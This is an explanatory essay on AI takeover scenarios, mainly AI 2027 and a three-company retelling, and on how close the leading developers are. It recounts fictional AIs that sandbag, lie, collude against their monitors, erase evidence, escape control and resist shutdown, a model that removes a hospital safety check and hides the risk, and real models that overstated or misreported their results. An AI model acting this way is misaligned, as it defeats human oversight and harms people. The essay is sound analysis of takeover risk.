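# How AI takeover and arms-race scenarios change when several developers are nearly level

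## What do AI takeover scenarios assume about who is ahead?

AI takeover scenarios describe, step by step, how AI systems could irreversibly gain control over the future. Forecasters and safety researchers write them to turn a general worry into a sequence of events that others can dispute. In many of them, one company pulls away from everyone else, and much of what happens depends on that assumption.

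A *misaligned AI* pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen because engineers don't write a modern AI model's goals in code. They train a large neural network, reward the behaviour they want, and then test the result. These tests can't distinguish an honest model from one that only looks honest wherever a tester can check. For an *AI takeover*, a misaligned system must also be capable enough to outmanoeuvre the people who could switch it off. In most scenarios, those people have already given it computers, money and a say in decisions.

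Events in these scenarios usually move fast because of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, the improved systems do that research better, and years of progress happen in months. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, measure this effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power, to which they attribute about half of current AI progress.

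A developer's *lead* is the time its rivals would need to reach the capability it has now, usually given in months. In an intelligence explosion with a multiplier of 10, two months of work yield twenty months of ordinary algorithmic progress, so a gap that customers would barely notice today could become a large difference in ability. An advantage large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else is called a *decisive strategic advantage*. Defence officials in *AI 2027* worry that a six-month lead in AI might let one country blind another's defences through cyberattacks.

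Whether anyone gets that far ahead decides what kind of future follows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the question in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a *unipolar* outcome one dominant actor shapes the future, and in a *multipolar* outcome several actors do, none of whom the others can overrule. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later gave a simple model of how a lead decides between the two. It has two power-seeking AI systems, one of which starts earlier. Let LT be the lag between their starts, AT the time a system needs to plan and carry out an attack, and DT the time it needs to prepare a defence. The earlier system disables the later one, and the outcome is unipolar, when

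AT < LT + DT.

The time each system takes to become dangerous doesn't affect the result, because the model makes it the same for both. If an attack takes ten days and a defence five, any lag longer than five days is enough for the earlier system to defeat the later one. A one-month gap between two companies would be ample, even though it sounds nearly level. If an attack takes a hundred days and a defence twenty, the same gap leaves both systems standing. As the lag shrinks towards zero, the result depends only on whether attack or defence is quicker. For someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate a probability of at least 92% for a unipolar outcome. That figure illustrates the method and is not a forecast. The model also assumes that the earlier system attacks as soon as it can and that the two never bargain, whereas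 the systems in *AI 2027* do bargain.

### The story of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario moves slightly faster than they expected. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

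In the story, the fictional OpenBrain is the leading US company, and the other companies trail it by 3 to 9 months. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, and in January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace. China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and short of chips. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in less than two hours. The theft narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because OpenBrain still has twice DeepCent's computing power.

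Research then moves too fast for the humans who are supposed to direct it. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check. It plans to build the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of following the company's written rules.

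In AI 2027, two findings suggest that Agent-4 is misaligned. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been putting effort into doing them badly. Probes of the network's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover during work that gives no reason for them. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and the public is furious. A joint committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, without proof that it is misaligned and with the rival developer DeepCent two months behind.

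In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which makes itself indispensable to the company and then to the government. China, now three months behind and frightened of its own AI, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause, but the President turns them down because America is winning. Both countries hand their military build-up to their AI systems. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two misaligned systems, although officials believe it will serve both nations. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

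The slowdown ending begins with a 6–4 vote the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, questions isolated copies about their research, and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in English that humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December 2027 the change has eliminated OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. OpenBrain recovers because the President has merged its US rivals' chips into it, giving it five times DeepCent's computing power. In April 2028 it builds Safer-4, an aligned superintelligence. Safer-4 makes a deal with DeepCent's misaligned system, which accepts a share of the resources of space, and humans survive under the authority of a small committee of executives and officials. AI 2027 presents this branch as the most likely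 way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, but does not recommend it as a plan.

### What depends on there being one leader

In AI 2027, a ten-person committee's vote determines which of the two endings follows. The vote can be decisive only because no other American company has anything like Agent-4. In July 2027 the other US companies release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are roughly half a year behind. DeepCent is the only competitor close enough to benefit from a pause. If two more American companies were one month behind, a vote to shut down Agent-4 would decide little beyond what OpenBrain does. Within weeks another company would have a model of similar ability, probably trained in a similar way and possibly misaligned in the same way. The committee would need to know how its rivals' models were behaving, and it has no authority over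 them.

The plot also has only one AI system that matters inside the United States. Agent-4's monitors are its own weaker predecessors. In the race ending, Agents 2, 3 and 4 monitor Agent-5, but by then Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. No other American company has an equally capable system that could check the research, expose the lies or compete for the government's trust. Agent-5's nearest peer is DeepCent's model, which works out in 2028 what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it.

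Having a single leading company also simplifies the government's position. The White House gets its briefings through one company, tightens one contract and puts its officials on one committee. Its emergency plan is to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which assumes that everyone can see which company should receive them. The trailing companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support. Three companies with equally good models would each have a claim to that support.

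Other parts of the story would still hold in a closer race. Training that rewards the appearance of honesty could produce a misaligned model at any company, and Chinese spies could steal from whichever one had the weakest security. Pressure from China also does not depend on a single American company being ahead.

### The objection that the real companies are close together

The most direct challenge to this premise came from Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* gives Harms's personal views, not the institute's. Harms admires the AI 2027 scenario and also expects disaster, but calls the idea of a leader three or more months ahead of its competitors "very wrong". Harms describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "largely within spitting distance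 of each other" and argues that the race between them should be a big part of the story.

Harms expects followers to stay close because they benefit from the leader's work. Researchers take their knowledge to new employers, people talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it, and Harms expects knowledge to keep spreading in these ways. In Harms's version of early 2027, competitors are training their own equivalents of Agent-2 less than two months behind the leader. By August, there are several "countries of geniuses" in data centres instead of one, and China may have caught up or taken the lead because it has pooled its efforts while the American companies still distrust one another.

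Harms acknowledges the counterargument that leads will compound, because the company with the best internal model does the fastest research and so gets the next model sooner. In *AI 2027*, this effect widens OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals even though they are also spending heavily.

In the discussion of the essay, one of the people who run the scenario team's wargames replied that the wargames do treat the companies separately. This person thought the race had come to look closer over the previous six months, which counted against the assumption of a single leader in *AI 2027*, but still defended that assumption as a reasonable guess. They attributed the tie to OpenAI's faltering and predicted that regression to the mean would give one company a lead of a couple of months within a few years.

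Regression to the mean supports that defence only if the industry normally has a clear leader, and Harms reads the same history as a leader's advantage wearing away. A lead of a couple of months is also shorter than the 3 to 9 months in the scenario, and too short to keep American rivals out of a decision like the vote on Agent-4. By the start of 2026, the scenario's own team had narrowed the lead further. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), several companies are competing for the lead and two rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month.

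Harms does not think a closer race would save anyone. The essay describes fiercer competition, worse security and more confusion than *AI 2027*, but it ends in much the same way. A close race between developers could therefore change nearly every step of a takeover scenario without changing the outcome.

### Close in what sense?

Near-equality means that several developers are within about one to three months of the most capable one. When arguing about it, people often conflate gaps that have different causes and consequences.

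Harms means the gap among American companies. These companies hire from the same pool of researchers, buy many of the same chips and answer to the same government, which could in principle order all of them to stop or to merge. The gap between the United States and China depends more on chip supply, export controls and espionage, and no authority governs both countries. The two gaps can differ in size. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027, while OpenBrain's American rivals are about six months behind. The scenario already describes a close race, but one between countries. Harms expects both gaps to be small.

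Comparisons of either gap usually rely on released models, which can be misleading. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. A note in *AI 2027* argues that the true gap was larger, because OpenAI had probably had a model about as good as R1 for some months before releasing o1. Companies have more reason to hold models back once those models speed up research, because they can gain more by using their best system than by selling it. In the scenario, OpenBrain never releases Agent-2. When its American rivals release strong models in July 2027, it responds with Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of a model it has used since spring, and they no longer appear to be catching up. Released models can also make a gap look too large, because a company with little on the market may privately be level with the leader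 without its competitors or government knowing.

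## How close are the leading developers, and would a small lead stay small?

Outsiders can compare only released models, and on those the leading companies are close. The best-known comparison is Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the rating of each company's best model in March 2026: 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI.

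If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, voters should prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a 22-point lead over OpenAI's model, Anthropic's would get about 53% of the votes. A tester would need roughly a thousand votes to be confident that Anthropic's model was better. Gaps between leading developers used to be much wider. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model scored 1,322 and Google's 1,117, which would give OpenAI about 76% of the votes. In the previous year's edition of the report, the top four models still spanned about 97 points.

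Arena measures which answers people like. Two models can answer everyday questions equally well and still differ in how well they would carry out a month of AI research. Companies can also tune their models to Arena, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high rating partly reflects such tuning.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), a statistical model estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones. It then gives each AI model the single score that best predicts all of its results, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale.

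Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in October 2026 with 169 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so the top score had risen by about 1.4 points a month. At that pace, Google was about two months behind. All three companies meet the definition of near-equality, at least for released models.

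A tie on the index can still hide differences between models. Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of eleven valuable fields, but also found it weak at software engineering. Software engineering is a large part of AI research, so the company with the highest overall score may not have the best model for speeding up its own research.

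Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that the group applies to human employees. A month later their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on the index, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard for an employee. The October round had only eleven tasks, so a few results could change an average substantially. Even so, a 17-point difference suggests that the two models are not interchangeable.

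### The gap between the United States and China

On Arena, the best Chinese model was 39 points behind the best American one in March 2026, which means it would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. The gap is larger on other measures. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so how far these models lag is a rough guide to China's position. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It is larger in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart place GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

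In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi-K3, one week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi-K3 beat Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks. scaling01 estimated Kimi-K3's lag behind American models by finding when they had first performed as well. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On the ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

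Both figures measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which nobody can observe directly. scaling01 estimated it by extending the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai until they reached the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The two companies would need almost nine months from that announcement, with a plausible range of about 6.6 to 12.5 months. So Chinese developers were about one and a half, five or nine months behind, depending on the index and on whether the gap is measured backwards or forwards.

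The gap appears larger in computing power than in test scores. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about national totals, but it is consistent with a wider shortage, since Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia. Chinese developers also have less money to spend on chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

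### Why estimates in months are fragile

Companies improve their models continuously, but outsiders see the improvement only when a new model comes out. Between releases, a company seems to fall a month further behind every month. In early September 2026, Google's latest entry on the ECI, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, which cut Google's apparent lag behind the leading score of 169 from almost nine months to about two. Flash is Google's line of smaller models, so the September score probably understated what Google could do at the time.

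First place changes just as abruptly. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models shows that Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the top score on November 18, 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it 23 days later, on December 11.

Converting points into months adds another uncertainty, because the same number of points can represent different lengths of time. Epoch AI compares the 8-point lag of open-weight models to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, yet the open-weight lag was only four months. The top score barely moved between August and October 2025, then rose by more than 8 points in five months.

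The scores are also imprecise. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 had an ECI of 158, with a confidence interval from 155 to 166, and the intervals for Google's and Anthropic's best listed models covered nearly the same range. All of these intervals extend further above the score than below it, which suggests that part of the error affects every model alike and matters less for their ranking. But revisions to the scores can be as large as the gaps between models. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164, while the October figures are 169 and 166.

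Saturated benchmarks make companies look closer than they are, because a test can't separate the leading models once they all get nearly every answer right. Faulty questions add noise. Stanford HAI cites a review that judged 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics problems, to be invalid. The skills that matter most for an intelligence explosion are also getting harder to measure, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review published in November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

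The most serious problem is that the strongest models may be unreleased. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. When Kimi-K3 appeared to catch up in July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished training GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 and were holding them back. Both models were at or near the top of the index by October. Hiding models like this would also make it harder for developers to trust an agreement to slow down.

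OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published internal data on pretraining loss that could make comparison easier. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and acknowledged that it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

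These curves don't yet give the gap between the companies. A loss figure depends on the text used for the test, and OpenAI tests on its own code. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. At the index's recent pace, 22 points is more than a year of progress, so two companies with identical loss curves could be more than a year apart.

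### What one month is worth during a takeoff

How much a lead of a given number of months matters depends on how fast capability is rising. The economist Li Gan's model of the takeoff period, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), can be used to work out an example. It has a capability scale F that runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

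Research accelerates along the way for two reasons. More capable AI makes research more productive, by a factor of 10^F, so the same chips produce progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start. Computing power also doubles every six months. Because four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research, this second effect doubles the pace every year. Together they determine the month t in which a developer reaches capability F:

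t(F) = (12 / ln 2) × ln[1 + ((2^1.5 − 1) / 0.9) × (1 − 10^(−F))].

Solving for F gives capability as a function of time:

F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^1.5 − 1)].

Now suppose that a second developer follows exactly the same curve one month later.

| Months since the leader began | Leader's capability | Capability of a developer one month behind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
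| 6 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The lead is one month in every row, but it equals about 1% of the scale at the start and about 25% at the end. When the leader reaches 1, its AI makes research ten times as productive as at the start, while the follower's makes it 5.6 times as productive. At that point, a developer one week behind would be at about 0.93, and one three months behind would be at only 0.49. A company described as nearly level could therefore be only halfway through the takeoff period when the leader completes it.

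These numbers are calculated from an illustrative curve. Gan describes the baseline as a scenario, not an estimate of any company's capabilities, and took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A quarter of the scale also doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of military or economic power. The general pattern depends less on the exact numbers, because a constant lead in months becomes a growing lead in ability on any curve that steepens this sharply.

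In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, written in 2019, several years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo made a related argument that one project could come to dominate the world even if takeoff lasted years, because when technology advances faster, the same lead in time covers a larger difference in technology. Many people had assumed that this could happen only through a sudden jump in AI capability.

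### What could lengthen or shorten a lead

A lead can compound in capability, as the table shows, without growing in months. If a developer's rate of progress depended only on how capable its AI was, a follower one month behind would repeat the leader's path, including every acceleration, and stay one month behind. The lead would lengthen only if the leader had an advantage that the follower didn't also get a month later.

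More chips would be enough to give one of two level developers a lead. Suppose both enter Gan's takeoff period on the same day, but the second has half as much computing power for research throughout. The first finishes in 18 months and the second in about 22, a gap of about four months. When the first reaches 1, the second is at about 0.44.

Any divergence in the leading companies' supplies of chips therefore matters. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If those growth rates continued for a year, Anthropic's spending would grow by a third relative to OpenAI's. On Gan's assumption that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, Anthropic's research would speed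 up by about 15% relative to OpenAI's. The difference in computing power between American and Chinese developers could be much larger.

Growth in computing power can also shorten a lead. The table assumes that the follower gets everything one month late, including chips. If both developers have the same computing power on any given date, the late starter has more at each stage than the leader had at that stage. On Gan's curve, a developer that starts one month late then finishes only about eleven days late, and stands at 0.89 when the leader reaches 1. Two rivals that can buy the same chips at the same time might therefore converge during a takeoff, as long as neither has another advantage.

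Knowledge that leaks from the leader also helps keep a lead small. Harms lists channels such as staff moves, publications and espionage, which let a follower avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments. Other companies can learn where to look even from a rumour that some method works.

A rival can also learn from the model itself. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, or uses the stronger one to grade its model's answers. Anthropic has reported tracing large-scale distillation attempts to Chinese developers. scaling01 notes that since about August to October 2025, Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having fewer chips. Possible reasons include distillation, the fact that catching up is easier than exploring, and training specifically for well-known tests. The comparison covers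 only the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, and scaling01 doesn't regard the timing as good evidence for when distillation began.

Most of these channels would weaken if companies kept their best systems to themselves. A rival can't distil a model it can't query, and companies have less reason to publish methods that give them an edge. A researcher who changes employers can take an idea along, but not the AI systems and chips that test thousands more. Stealing model weights would become more valuable, because the weights would contain much of the company's ability to do research. Even so, a thief with fewer chips could stay behind, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*.

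Leaks also take time. A follower that learns every important idea two months late may never fall more than two months behind, but on Gan's curve it would be at only 0.60 when the leader reaches 1. The spread of knowledge can limit how many months a follower trails by while the gap in ability keeps growing.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

All of this would matter much less if AI contributed little to its own development, but the most detailed look inside a company suggests that AI already contributes a lot. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively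 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that the team considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises instead that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

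Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when AI plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the METR report as evidence that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

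OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is a second sign of acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in computing power, so one would expect progress to slow.

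The break could have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once, with much more computing power than in its previous successful runs. On this account, OpenAI was catching up on progress it had missed. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is right. The timing is consistent with both explanations, and one company's loss curve isn't enough to tell which is correct.

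Much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from better methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who names more efficient use of computing power as a very large component of it. Better methods could widen a lead quickly, because a company can apply them without waiting for new chips, but rivals could also close the lead quickly, because a method is easier to copy than a data centre.

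Models look much weaker in tests of whether they can invent such methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. Each had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

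The October trial on Epoch AI's own work showed a similar weakness. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A human researcher would have to catch the mistake before using the result.

These findings are compatible with METR's. A company can move faster if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people choose what to try and judge the results. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, which suggests that they find the agents useful. But as long as people supply most of the ideas, those who leave can take the best ideas with them. The argument that a leader's AI will put it too far ahead for rivals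 to catch up is stronger for a stage when AI also chooses the experiments, and the October tests show that publicly available models had not reached that stage.

Acceleration has not separated the leaders so far either. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year and OpenAI 14, a difference that would have separated the two companies if it had lasted. By October they were tied at 169. Google, which had fallen behind the Chinese companies on the Artificial Analysis trend lines in July, was three ECI points away. Three months is a short test, and it covers only the models the companies chose to release.

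## What happens in a worked scenario with three nearly equal companies?

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* retells *AI 2027* with a closer race. The AI Futures Project published it on its blog on January 11, 2026. Veld wrote it as a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project helped choose the events and consider them at least plausible.

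Veld makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. First, OpenBrain no longer dominates the American race, because its rivals NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are only one month behind going into 2027. Second, the misaligned system Agent-4 now resists, whereas in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* OpenBrain switches it off without a struggle. The smaller changes are that alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and AI's powers of persuasion and manipulation matter more.

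The one-month gap was a reasonable assumption. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months, compared with 3 to 9 months in the original scenario. A reader of the project's blog objected that no company was in the lead any more, since each was ahead in a different area.

Veld kept the original dates because changing them too would have made it harder to tell what caused what. Veld expects events to unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035 if takeoff is fast. The team's forecasts have since moved closer to the story. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In the story, Agent-4 reaches that level in September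 2027.

### Three companies become one

At the start of the AI Futures Project's story, the three American companies have different strengths. Elaris sells a very reliable personal assistant, NeuroMorph's model leads on nearly every coding benchmark, and OpenBrain has the best automated researcher. OpenBrain gets its one-month lead by using its next model, Agent-2, in its own research. DeepCent is more than six months behind until Chinese hackers steal Agent-2 for it, as they do in *AI 2027*.

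OpenBrain then lets its model reason in *neuralese*, streams of numbers that carry more information than words but people can't read. NeuroMorph quickly does the same with Neuro-2. Elaris tries neuralese too, but finds it makes cheating and other bad behaviour harder to catch. Because its reputation depends on reliability, Elaris keeps its model Elara-2 reasoning in text, even though that is less efficient.

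In May and June, executives argue about whether to sell their best models. Some want more time to fix faults and would rather use the chips for research. Others reply that a company can't keep building data centres without revenue and investment, which will go to whoever reaches the market first. Those in favour of selling win the argument. The new agents can take over a large share of software engineering and other remote work, so profits soar and unemployment jumps.

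One hospital network has Neuro-2 update the software that dispenses its medication. To make the system faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that rarely triggers, and four intensive-care patients die from extra doses the check would have stopped. NeuroMorph's researchers discover that Neuro-2 knew about the risk and didn't tell the engineers. Protests break out in several states, and NeuroMorph takes the model off the market. The White House puts more officials into all three companies. Congress passes a long-debated bill requiring the companies to give their model weights to the Department of Energy for national security tests, and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

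NeuroMorph's safety team also finds that its models' cheating had appeared to decline largely because the models had become better at hiding it. The company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. NeuroMorph's next model, Neuro-3, behaves better, but its developers can't tell whether they have fixed the problem or made it harder to detect. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to train its own neuralese model, Elara-3, without the bad behaviour it saw in its earlier attempt.

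By then OpenBrain is pulling ahead, and the heads of NeuroMorph and Elaris are privately discussing a merger. In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, and, as in *AI 2027*, an internal memo sets out the evidence that it is misaligned. Agent-4 escapes OpenBrain's control, and copies of it end up in China and later in many other countries. DeepCent's misaligned model, Deep-1, joins forces with Agent-4 because each would otherwise probably lose out to the United States.

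On October 10 a whistleblower leaks the memo. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge under the Elaris name. NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the new company, and Elara-3 is its only flagship model. The President then orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment.

Within a week the two systems run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. The human experts find the results ambiguous. They judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and warn that a misaligned system at this level could probably protect its goals from retraining. The President therefore orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4, but lets Elaris keep running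 Elara-3 under strict controls.

DeepCent has meanwhile used Agent-4's help to build Deep-2, and in November American intelligence concludes that China is ahead. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. The United States, which started the year with three nearly equal companies, now has one national project. More than 300,000 automated researchers work on improving Elara-3, and Elaris devotes 20% of its computing power to alignment and control.

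### The division of space

Agent-4 contacts political leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them keep up. The US threatens to punish any government that runs Agent-4. It also offers 15% of its AI computing power and access to Elara-3 to countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres. Its closest allies accept. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, refuse and begin using Agent-4, which gains control of much of their military technology.

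Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that an attempt to take over the world has only a 10% chance of success. They also expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon, because the US has far more chips. On December 4, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The US destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but follows Elara-3's advice to go no further.

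The two misaligned systems then offer to leave Earth alone if Elara-3 lets them have most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%, while Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The White House accepts. Other governments learn only about an arms control treaty. A new system called Consensus-1 will enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space.

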